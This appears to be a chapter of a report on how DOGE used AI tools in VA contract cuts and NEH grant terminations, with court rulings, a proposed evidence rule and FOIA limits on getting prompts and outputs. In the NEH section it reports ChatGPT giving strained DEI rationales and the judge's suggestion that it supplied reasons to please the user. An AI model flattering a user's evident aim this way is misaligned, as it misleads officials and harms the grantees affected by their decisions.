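There is better evidence about how much time reviewers had, although most of it predates the tool. An internal email limited staff to 255 characters to justify keeping a contract. The VA's inspector general later found that on February 21, 2025, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, clear them with deputy under secretaries and report on them, or about 95 an hour, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). When some offices missed the deadline, VA senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway, the director of one contracting office told the inspector general.

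VA reviewers had a questionnaire, similar to Lavingia's prompt, on whether a contract provided direct care to veterans, needed skills the VA couldn't hire, or was only administrative support. The staff answering it knew what the contracts were for, but they had too little time to use it properly. VA leaders kept issuing orders after Lavingia delivered his list. Between February and June, they issued at least 47 instructions to justify, end, pause or reinstate contracts.

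### What senators asked for and what they got

Lawmakers first tried to get a list of the canceled contracts. They had been asking the VA about DOGE's work there since February 12, 2025. By May they had received "no substantive response," according to their letter quoted in House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats' *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts*. On May 16 the department sent a list of more than 445 terminated contracts. Kasperowicz said in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts While Keeping Congress Mostly in the Dark* (2025) that the list was shorter than the announced 585 because winding a contract down can take months. That would explain the missing entries, but the senators also complained that some of the listed entries were wrong.

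Four days after ProPublica's story, Democrats and the independent senator Angus King held a forum on the cancellations. ProPublica quoted King as saying, "The simplest thing is to send us a list." Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025) reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal objected to using AI to "identify keywords in the contract." The tool didn't quite work that way. A keyword search would have been cruder but easier to check, because anyone could rerun it and get the same list.

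On June 13 Blumenthal and King wrote to David Case, the VA's acting inspector general. Their letter, published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), asked for a review of the cancellations as a whole and put specific questions about AI:

- which of the contracts Lavingia had identified the VA then terminated, and what each was for
- what assignment and instructions he had received, whether they included using AI, and who approved the code
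- how the VA protected personal information
- whether any of this broke a law, regulation or policy

Answers to these would have filled most of the gaps that ProPublica's reporting left.

The inspector general published the review in September 2026. It covered 2,210 contract actions, which include individual orders under larger contracts. The VA had terminated 435 of them "for convenience," meaning that the government ended them because it judged this to be in its own interest. The other 1,775 had either been reinstated or never terminated that way (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The 435 were worth about $1.1 billion, whereas the department had first reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). The savings would be less than $1.1 billion if the VA had already spent part of that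 money.

The lists sent to Congress were as inaccurate as the senators had said. In May 2025 the VA valued one contract action at more than $21 billion, when it was worth just over $74 million. In July the department listed 1,667 contracts as terminated or about to be. The inspector general found 366, and the VA later reinstated 17 of those. Most of the rest were orders for items such as prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps that had ended normally. An official told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended."

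The $21 billion figure was the same type of mistake as the model's $34 million contract values, but nobody has attributed it to AI. A VA dashboard miscalculated contract values, and the people who compiled the lists did not know contracting terms well enough to notice.

The inspector general also concluded that contracting staff, though rushed, had generally followed the rules for ending contracts (Heckman, 2026, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). Those rules let the government end a contract largely at its own discretion, so following them doesn't show that the VA chose the right contracts to end.

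The VA sent Congress a corrected list on April 13, 2026, three months after the inspector general's office briefed VA procurement officials. The inspector general did not audit the new list and made no recommendations. Bureaucracy Times reported on the review, covering the deadlines, lists and dollar values, but it did not mention Lavingia's script or any answer to the senators' questions about AI. DOGE had dismissed Lavingia in May 2025, after he talked to the magazine Fast Company about his work. VA officials declined to say whether they would keep using the tool.

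## The humanities grants case: a lawsuit makes the ChatGPT records public

The senators who wrote to the VA's inspector general could only ask how DOGE had used AI to pick contracts. Scholars who lost grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) sued, and their lawyers got DOGE's prompt, its spreadsheets and the sworn testimony of the two men who had put them together.

NEH pays for research, archives, museum exhibits and documentaries. Between April 1 and 3, 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Two groups sued that May. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) led one, which consisted of three scholarly associations. The other consisted of the Authors Guild and seven grantees. The grantees included a biographer of the playwright Larry Kramer and a professor who said NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job. On May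 7, 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled for both groups without a trial.

### One question about 1,162 grants

NEH normally awards a grant after outside experts, its own staff and a council of private citizens have reviewed the application. It almost never terminates one. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of terminations, and in the examples he gave, the grantee had broken the terms.

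In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded under President Biden high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology." On March 12, NEH's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, who were both in their twenties and had no background in government, grants or the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal," "citizenship," "melting pot" and "gay," and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants."

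Fox then looked for more grants to end among those that staff had rated N/A. He sent ChatGPT the short description of each project with a standard question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt told ChatGPT to respond factually, start with yes or no, and explain the answer in under 120 characters. ACLS, which has published the evidence, counts 1,162 descriptions sent this way. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term.

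The words "at all" set a very low threshold. Most humanities projects involve somebody's history or culture, and ChatGPT could link some unlikely projects to DEI.

| What the grant was for | Part of ChatGPT's reason for "Yes" |
|---|---|
| An edition of all surviving inscribed laws from ancient Rome | "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house, the oldest in Albany, New York | "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" |
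| Digitizing Boston Pops radio broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes | the industry "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" |
| A medical humanities program at Georgetown University | better "well-being of pre-health students" |

Some of the answers ended in "#DEI," perhaps because a 120-character limit suggests a tweet.

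Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings. According to ACLS, he applied the DEI label to every grant that staff had flagged as at risk, which erased the difference between "high" and "low" ratings. McMahon found that DOGE ended 1,057 grants because it had labeled them DEI. Because the final lists also drew on the staff ratings, that number is not a count of ChatGPT's "yes" answers.

DOGE's lists named about 1,477 grants to cancel, so about 420 were cut for other reasons. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they wanted to end any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. They spared about 40 Biden-era grants, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

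One version of the termination letter didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. It told each recipient that the grant "materially fails to comply with the terms and conditions" of the agreement, and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. The claim of noncompliance was an official statement about a particular grantee, but DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had complied. The following month DOGE posted on X that it had canceled a list of NEH grants for "$163M in overall savings," and that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes." McMahon used the post as evidence of DOGE's motive, but her ruling does not verify the $163 million figure.

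### The file the government handed over

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets a judge set aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious." The judge must decide whether the agency acted reasonably given the information it had. Judges therefore normally look only at the administrative record, meaning all the material that the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. There is usually no trial or questioning of witnesses. This restriction keeps judges from remaking decisions that Congress gave to agencies, and it keeps agencies from defending a decision with reasons they thought of afterward.

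The agency compiles the record, and judges presume it is complete unless the challenger has good evidence that it isn't. That evidence is hard to find when the challenger has never seen the missing documents. Judges do look beyond the record the agency submitted when it has left out material it considered, when the record contains too little to explain the decision, or when there are strong signs of bad faith. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, partly because of evidence from outside the original record.

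In the NEH case, the government produced 27 documents, all of them NEH's own. They gave no criteria for choosing grants and didn't mention keyword searches or generative AI. They identified DOGE as having taken part in the terminations, but included none of DOGE's files. On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that the government had not produced the whole record. She ordered it to fill the gaps and allowed the plaintiffs to search for evidence themselves. About 3,700 more documents followed. She later wrote that the government hadn't made a good-faith search and had wrongly assured the court that the first file was complete.

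If the judge had accepted the first 27 documents, she would have reviewed the terminations without learning that ChatGPT had anything to do with them.

### Questions under oath

During discovery, the search for evidence in a lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, admit or deny specific facts in writing, and make witnesses available for depositions, where lawyers question them under oath. A judge can punish a party that refuses. The government may withhold privileged material, such as legal advice, but it has to list what it is withholding. DOGE never answered GAO's written questions about its savings page, but Fox and Cavanaugh, as defendants in a lawsuit, sat for depositions in January 2026.

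The documents were enough to reveal the prompt, but it took testimony to establish how little other review took place. Asked whether they had looked at grant applications or other sources, Cavanaugh answered, "We did not." Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step," but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, testified that he hadn't known ChatGPT was used and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. When lawyers showed him some of its reasons, he agreed that several made no sense. One was for a plan to digitize a medical library's flap books, which are old books with movable parts. ChatGPT had linked the plan to DEI for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts."

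The testimony also changed the outcome on one claim. In 2025, before discovery, McMahon ruled on the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds things in place while a case continues. She thought they would probably win on free speech, but that they had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority. After seeing the emails and depositions, she decided that claim in their favor too.

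Evidence from discovery often stays between the parties, but the plaintiffs attached theirs to the motion they filed on March 6, 2026. ACLS posted 39 exhibits and four deposition videos online. McMahon allowed the videos to appear online because they concerned the conduct of public officials, according to ACLS's *Ruling Allows Online Publication of Deposition Videos in NEH Funding Case* (2026).

### Why the government lost

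Congress gave power over NEH grants to the agency's chair, who must take advice from the council, and gave none to DOGE. The government argued that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had decided. But on April 1, 2025, McDonald had emailed Fox asking him to spare grants whose "DEI Rationale" showed no DEI component, adding, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh turned him down. Fox then sent the termination letters from an address outside NEH's system, with a typed signature that McDonald said he had not added. In a separate lawsuit over DOGE's records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory." McMahon held the government to that position, which meant DOGE had no power to end the grants.

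She also found that the terminations violated the First Amendment, which bars the government from penalizing private speech because of its viewpoint. The government replied that it doesn't have to subsidize every kind of speech. Congress can limit what a program pays for, and the Supreme Court has upheld a ban on using federal family-planning money for abortion. But Congress had put no such limit on NEH. It had told the agency to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture and to pay particular regard to underrepresented scholars. DOGE canceled existing grants because they had the qualities Congress had asked for.

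The third ground was the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), McMahon wrote that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to end grants. Fox, for example, defended ChatGPT's "Yes" for *My Underground Mother*, a documentary on Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust. He testified that the film was "inherently related to DEI" because it was about marginalized female voices and focused on Jewish culture.

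In its one argument specifically about AI, the government suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's work rather than its own. McMahon compared this to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for made-up citations in a brief. "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project," she wrote. DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the answers were the government's.

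McMahon did not hold that it is unlawful for an agency to use AI. Her reasoning would apply equally if Fox had read all 1,162 descriptions himself and written "DEI" next to the ones he disliked. The ruling also didn't depend on ChatGPT's mistakes. She made fun of several, including a whaling museum it had flagged for being "inclusive," but wrote that it didn't matter whether the classifications were coherent, because DOGE had set out to eliminate ideas it disfavored.

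McMahon did not decide the APA claim that ending grants this way was arbitrary and capricious, the one claim that would have tested the quality of the method. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether trial judges can hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs would have gained nothing more by winning it. The case therefore set no precedent on whether one undefined yes-or-no question is a reasonable basis for an official decision.

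The government's best chance of getting the whole case dismissed also rested on those emergency orders. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, and the government argued that a dispute over canceled grants is a contract dispute. McMahon answered that the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power, and that they wanted a decision undone rather than damages. The Court of Federal Claims could not have undone it. The Supreme Court's orders were split and provisional, so another judge could read them differently, and the ruling is probably most vulnerable to appeal on this point.

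The same problem limits what the plaintiffs won. McMahon's 2025 injunction suspended the terminations and stopped NEH from spending the money elsewhere, but she did not order NEH to pay because she believed only the Court of Federal Claims could do so, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. In the final opinion, she wrote that forcing the government to pay the grants might still require a separate suit there.

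In August 2025, ACLS also went to the federal appeals court in New York to challenge McMahon's dismissal of the plaintiffs' claims about closed NEH offices and eliminated programs. It was still pursuing those claims after the ruling to restore funding, according to its press release *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*. The headline should refer to the National Endowment for the Humanities.

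### Running the prompt again

The exhibits include the grant descriptions, the question and ChatGPT's answers, which is nearly everything a person would need to repeat Fox's exercise. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can compare the instructions with the output, whereas ProPublica's reporters needed a leak to do that for the VA tool.

McMahon's opinion quotes the prompt without its last sentence, an instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description." That sentence appears in ACLS's list of exhibits. Someone who copied the prompt from the opinion would be running a slightly different one. Even the complete prompt is unlikely to reproduce the original answers exactly, because ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run and OpenAI has since replaced the models it used in March 2025.

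The more useful experiment is to remove "at all" from the prompt, or add a definition of DEI, and count how many answers change. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please the user. ChatGPT could have learned from repetition only if many descriptions went into the same conversation. If Fox's script or spreadsheet sent each one separately, any push toward "Yes" must have come from the wording. A checker could test McMahon's guess by running the descriptions both in one conversation and separately, then comparing the answers.

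One person could also measure precision by reading all 1,162 descriptions, which would take about 39 hours at two minutes each, so there is no need for a sample. The reader would need a definition of DEI, which Fox never supplied. McMahon used one from an appeals court, that DEI conveys the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. By that standard, the Roman laws and the Boston Pops are plainly errors, though readers would disagree about others. McMahon's examples, like ProPublica's from the VA, don't show how common the errors were.

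### Idaho and Houston: secret formulas in court

Two earlier lawsuits forced officials to disclose calculations that didn't involve chatbots. Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state called the formula a trade secret and refused to explain the cuts. The people affected sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the judge made the state disclose the formula. Experts then found that Idaho had built it on poor data, after throwing out about two-thirds of its records. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new one.

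In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), less was disclosed. Houston's school district rated teachers, and dismissed some, using scores that the software company SAS calculated from students' test results. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert got much more access to the code than any teacher would and still failed to reproduce the scores.

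The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check whether the scores were right, though he didn't rule that the scores were wrong. (A Dutch court raised a similar objection in 2020, when it stopped the fraud-detection system SyRI.) He also thought SAS could keep its secrets and that, if the teachers won, the remedy would be to end the policy of firing people over scores nobody could check. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

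Due process was a natural argument for people with an existing right to a job or to care. NEH's grantees won on other grounds, and the method in their case was simpler to examine. Experts had to study the formulas in Idaho and Houston, but a judge could read Fox's method herself because it was one short paragraph of English.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

AI answers can also be offered as proof in court. US evidence rules require expert witnesses to show that their methods, including any AI tools, are reliable, but the rules leave a gap for other witnesses. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

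In 2025 the federal judiciary's evidence committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would have held "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to the standards for expert testimony. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). On May 7, 2026, by coincidence the day of the NEH ruling, the committee decided not to go ahead for now.

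Judge Jesse Furman (2026), the committee's chair, wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. They disagreed about whether a rule was needed. A few saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that courts were already seeing AI evidence without expert witnesses, especially in criminal cases.

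The committee's new draft covers only artificial intelligence. It requires advance notice to the other side and, except in unusual circumstances, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The accompanying note would have judges consider whether the output "can be reproduced or audited" and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, judges should usually exclude the evidence unless validation studies show a low error rate.

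DOGE's "DEI rationales" would do badly on almost all of this, but Rule 707 wouldn't have affected the NEH case, because the plaintiffs used ChatGPT's answers to prove what DOGE had done, not to prove that the answers were correct. The rule also wouldn't stop an agency from announcing a fraud total produced by a model or canceling a grant because of a model's output. It would apply if government lawyers offered that output in court as proof of fraud.

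The new draft would need another round of public comment. In June 2026 the committee that oversees all the federal court rules decided not to recommend action for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The evidence committee scheduled an October symposium to hear from AI experts on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

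## The DOGE records lawsuit and the limits of the US Freedom of Information Act

The scholars who sued over the humanities grants could question DOGE's staff under oath because they had lost money. Most people who doubt an official claim have no such loss to sue over, so their usual route is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Requesters don't have to give a reason, and an agency that refuses a request has to justify the refusal if the requester sues. But FOIA applies only to agencies, and the Trump administration maintains that the US DOGE Service, the White House unit at the center of DOGE, isn't one.

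On January 24, 2025, four days after Trump created the DOGE Service, the nonprofit watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked it for organizational charts, financial disclosures, and messages between DOGE staff and federal agencies. CREW did not ask about AI, but a request for a prompt or spreadsheet in the DOGE Service's own files would meet the same objection, so the case matters to anyone trying to check a figure that DOGE produced.

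The White House budget office accepted the request and promised to speed it up. After CREW sued in February, the government suggested that the office had accepted it by mistake.

### When a White House office is an agency

Congress added the Executive Office of the President to FOIA's definition of an agency in 1974. Read literally, the definition covers every office around the president, but lawmakers said at the time that they did not mean to include the president's personal staff or units whose "sole function is to advise and assist the President." The Supreme Court adopted that narrower reading in 1980, in a case about Henry Kissinger's telephone notes.

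Courts therefore ask whether a White House unit has "substantial independent authority," a phrase from a 1971 appeals court decision. They look at how closely the unit works with the president, what powers he has given it, and whether it has a structure of its own. The old Office of Science and Technology was an agency because it evaluated federal research programs, while the National Security Council is not one, despite its influence.

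Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal district court in Washington applied this test on March 10, 2025, in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. DOGE Service*, and found that the DOGE Service was probably an agency. Trump's first executive order had set up DOGE to "implement" his agenda, which goes beyond advising on it. Musk and Trump both talked as though DOGE made decisions, and Musk boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper." DOGE had also claimed credit for ending 104 diversity contracts and 89 Education Department contracts, which Cooper reasoned would take authority.

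Much of this evidence came from news reports and DOGE's own boasts. Cooper acknowledged the reliance on the press but noted that the government had not disputed any of the facts. In other lawsuits, the government had argued that the DOGE Service was an agency under a different law. Cooper quoted another judge who had called it a "Goldilocks entity" because the government treated it as an agency only when that suited its case.

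The judge ordered the DOGE Service to process the request quickly but set no deadline. CREW had wanted all the records, including those from the budget office, by the day of the ruling. The budget office had 35 other fast-tracked requests ahead of CREW's.

### The fight over evidence

The government did not appeal, but asked Cooper to rule in its favor based on a short statement by Amy Gleason, the DOGE Service's acting administrator. She said that the unit had no authority of its own, that Musk did not work there, and that the DOGE teams inside agencies answered to those agencies. CREW asked to test these claims, and in April 2025 Cooper allowed it to send written questions, demand documents and depose Gleason. An appeals court refused to stop him, so the government went to the Supreme Court.

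The Supreme Court responded on June 6, 2025, with a brief order (*Order List*, 2025). It ruled that CREW could not demand to know what the DOGE Service had recommended to agencies, or whether they had followed the advice, because an office's ability to persuade agencies does not make it an agency under the Act. The majority also told judges to show restraint over internal executive branch communications, and sent the case back for the appeals court to narrow Cooper's order. Three justices would have left Cooper's order unchanged.

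CREW dropped every question about recommendations, and in July the appeals court let the rest of its discovery requests stand: nine written questions, six requests to admit or deny facts, some documents and Gleason's deposition. Later that month Cooper denied the government's request for judgment as premature, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*. But the Supreme Court had frozen discovery until it finished with the case, and on October 13, 2026, it agreed to hear the government again. A ruling is likely in summer 2027, according to FedScoop's *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* (2026).

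Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), the government's lawyers, argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that discovery would give CREW much of what it seeks under FOIA before any court has finally decided that FOIA applies. The complaint is reasonable, because CREW's remaining questions cover the names, dates of employment and duties of everyone who worked for DOGE. The government wants judges to decide whether a unit is an adviser by looking only at the statutes and orders that give it its powers.

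The weakness of that approach is that the executive branch writes the documents. Maier, Sus and colleagues (2026), in *Brief in Opposition for Respondent Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington*, point out that a president could use an unpublished memo to give a White House unit real power and still keep the unit's records out of FOIA's reach. They also cite the humanities ruling, in which Judge McMahon found that "DOGE was calling the shots." Sauer (2026), in *Reply Brief for Petitioners*, answers that the ruling concerned discrete actions at one agency, and that CREW and the lower courts keep confusing the DOGE Service with the DOGE teams.

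Both questions in the Supreme Court petition are about how much discovery a judge may allow, though news coverage such as Kunzelman (2026), *Supreme Court will hear the Trump administration’s argument that DOGE is exempt*, has presented the case as a decision on whether DOGE is exempt. If the government wins on discovery, the case could go back to Cooper, who has already written that the wording of the executive orders suggests independent authority. CREW could have a precedent by the fall of 2027 but still no records.

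The government's argument helps requesters in one way. If the DOGE teams belong to their host agencies, so do their records, and nobody disputes that FOIA covers the Department of Veterans Affairs or the National Endowment for the Humanities. Someone who wants a DOGE team's prompt could therefore request it from the agency where the team worked. But if the DOGE Service is purely advisory, its own files fall under the Presidential Records Act, which keeps a president's records closed to public requests for five years after he leaves office, or until January 2034 for Trump's second term.

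### Records, not answers

A FOIA request to an ordinary agency, such as the invented one that announced $585 million in benefit fraud, covers only documents the agency already has. The agency does not have to explain the figure, rerun the model or investigate a sample of the flags. If nobody ever worked out what share of the flags were right, the agency will have no estimate to release. A reply saying so is still useful, provided the agency searched properly, because it means officials announced $585 million without a written estimate of their error rate.

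In 1993 a federal judge treated programs that government scientists had written for one study as records under the Freedom of Information Act, because the programs showed how the scientists had handled their data. In 1998 another judge refused to treat general-purpose conferencing software as a record. By that distinction, an agency's own script and prompt seem to be records, but the commercial model that runs them does not.

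Vendors' files are harder to get under FOIA. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study were not agency records, because the university researchers had kept them, even though the government had a right to ask for them. Congress has since extended FOIA to records that a contractor manages on an agency's behalf. The law probably still doesn't cover a test that a vendor ran for itself and never sent to the agency.

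Another question is whether anyone kept the prompt. Federal law defines records as recorded information, in any form, that an agency makes or receives in its work and that is worth preserving as evidence of its decisions and operations. The National Archives' general schedule for short-lived records lets staff discard "intermediary" material once they have used it to make something else, unless they need it as evidence of how the agency reached a decision. An employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph can therefore delete the exchange. But the question DOGE asked ChatGPT about 1,162 grants, and the answers, are evidence of a decision and should be kept.

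Trial runs fall in between. Suppose staff tried three prompts and announced the total from the one that flagged the most people. The two rejected prompts would show how much the total depended on wording, but they are also the records an employee would be most likely to throw away. FOIA offers no remedy once they are gone, because the Supreme Court held in the Kissinger case that the law does not require an agency to retrieve records it no longer holds. Cooper ordered the DOGE Service to preserve its files partly because of reports that staff used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

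Public records requests can uncover officials' chatbot conversations. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom-of-information law to get ChatGPT prompts written by the technology secretary, Peter Kyle.

### Four exemptions

Even when a record exists, the agency may withhold it. Four of FOIA's nine exemptions fit parts of an AI pipeline.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government gets from somebody else. Until 2019, most courts asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. That year, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a South Dakota newspaper sought records of how much each store took in food stamps. The Supreme Court dropped the harm test and ruled for the stores. It held that information is confidential at least when it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner"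 and the government has promised to keep it private, but did not decide whether the promise is essential. The ruling makes it easy for a software company to protect its model, and an agency can strengthen the case for withholding by promising secrecy in the contract. The exemption doesn't cover what the agency produced itself, so a prompt written by federal staff, or their own test of a vendor's model, falls outside it unless it reveals the vendor's information.

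Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal discussions that came before a decision, so that staff can give frank advice. It would cover a memo arguing about where to set the threshold, but not the announced total. Whether it covers the final prompt is debatable. An agency could call the prompt a step on the way to a decision. A requester could answer that it was the rule the agency applied to a million people, and the Supreme Court has long refused to let agencies use this exemption to keep secret the rules they actually follow. Agencies generally have to separate out facts, such as the number of cases flagged, and release them.

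Exemption 6 covers personal information whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy. It rightly protects the names and medical details of the people in the data, but it gives no reason to withhold totals, and an agency can often remove the identities. In 2023 a federal appeals court in New York told the immigration agency ICE to replace the numbers that identified immigrants with meaningless codes, so that the American Civil Liberties Union could follow each case through ICE's databases. The judges did not consider this to be creating a new record. An agency could release a list of 58,500 flags in the same way, with a code, a reason, a dollar amount and an outcome for each. In a small program, though, even a few of these details can identify someone.

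Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement techniques and guidelines whose disclosure might help people break the law. It is the most serious obstacle to the disclosure of fraud models. The oldest dispute over such a model concerned the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which scores tax returns with a secret formula to decide which to audit. The IRS built the formula from intensive audits of randomly chosen returns, and in the 1970s Philip and Susan Long, a couple from Washington state, asked for the data from those audits. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled in *Long v. IRS* that computer tapes were records and that deleting names from them did not create new ones. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether anyone could still identify the taxpayers.

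Since 1981 Congress has let the IRS withhold its standards for choosing audits, and the data behind them, if the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. In 1992 another appeals court, in *Gillin v. IRS*, let the agency use Exemption 7(E) to withhold the scores themselves.

### Would publishing the rules help fraudsters?

The IRS argues, with good reason, that someone who knows exactly what triggers an audit can avoid it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. So many customers began splitting their deposits to stay below that amount that Congress made the practice a crime in 1986. In the invented benefits program, the model catches 9,000 of 10,000 people committing fraud. If publishing the rule let half of those 9,000 evade it, the agency would miss another $45 million in fraud a year. Publishing prompts carries an additional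 risk, because an applicant who knows what a language model looks for can write the application to steer its answer.

But this argument applies to rules, and most of what a checker needs is not a rule.

| If the agency published | What someone planning fraud would learn |
|---|---|
| Its definition of fraud and what it counted toward the total | Almost nothing, since the law already defines the offense |
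| How many flags investigators checked and how many were right | Nothing about how to avoid a flag |
| The share of all fraud that the model catches | The general odds, which could tempt people if they are low |
| The databases it compares | Which records to make consistent |
| The exact rules, weights and threshold, or a prompt still in use | How to stay just under the line |

The IRS's practice largely matches what the table suggests. It keeps the formula secret but has published what share of returns it audits and how many audits end with no change to the tax. A tax cheat can learn from those figures that the odds of an audit are low, and the IRS has accepted that drawback.

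Sensitivity also depends on whether people can change the information a model uses. Someone can adjust the income on a form but not a date of birth, so revealing that a model uses age gives a fraudster little help. It would be quite useful to honest people, because discrimination is likely to come from traits like age. Sensitivity depends, too, on whether the agency will use the rule again. DOGE's question about the humanities grants applied to projects that NEH had already approved, so there was no future applicant to warn. Rotterdam later gave reporters a welfare-fraud model that the city had stopped using. An old model may still resemble its successor, which is a reason to withhold some details temporarily but not to withhold everything permanently.

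The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many FOIA cases, has held that an agency needs to show only that it could reasonably expect a risk, not that harm is likely. But the agency must still explain logically how the disclosure would create that risk. It can easily do this for a threshold, but it is hard to see how it could for the statement that 62 of 400 sampled flags proved correct.

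### Delay

An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request, but the answer can simply state what it intends to do. In CREW's case, the government argued that even a fast-tracked response would take three years, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Why will it take DOGE three years to respond*. In March 2025 Cooper warned that litigation would also take years and that the information might be stale by the end. DOGE's temporary organization closed in July 2026, before any court had issued a final ruling on whether its parent was an agency.

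Staff cuts and new rules can add to the wait. A judge noted in *CREW v. CDC* (2026) that CREW sent five urgent requests to the Centers for Disease Control on April 1, 2025, the day of an agency-wide staff reduction. The Energy Department adopted a policy that could have let it close thousands of pending requests, but a federal court struck the policy down in August 2026, according to American Oversight (2026), the watchdog group that sued.

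A lawsuit at least produces some information. The agency usually has to give the court a list of the documents it is withholding, with a reason for each, and the judge can read the documents in private. A requester may learn from that list that a validation study exists.

### What to ask for

A vague request can fail before anyone looks for a record. In March 2026 a judge dismissed *Bennett v. USPS*, over a request for records on the Postal Service's business model, because the requester had not reasonably described what he wanted, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*. "All records about your use of AI" invites the same result. A better request quotes the claim, gives the date of the announcement and the office that made it, and asks for specific things:

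- the names of the databases used, the date of each extract and a list of the data fields
- the written definition of fraud, and the instructions for adding up the dollars
- the final prompt or script, with the model's name, version and settings and the date of the run
- any earlier prompts that staff tried, and the number of cases each one flagged
- the number of cases and dollars at each stage, from flagged to reviewed to confirmed
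- the instructions given to human reviewers, and how often they overruled the model
- any test, validation study or estimate of errors, including results the vendor sent to the agency
- the vendor's contract, with its terms on testing and confidentiality

The requester should ask for spreadsheets in their original format, with codes in place of names, and for every releasable part of any document the agency doesn't release in full. Asking the agency in writing to preserve the prompts and outputs also helps, in case staff consider them disposable.

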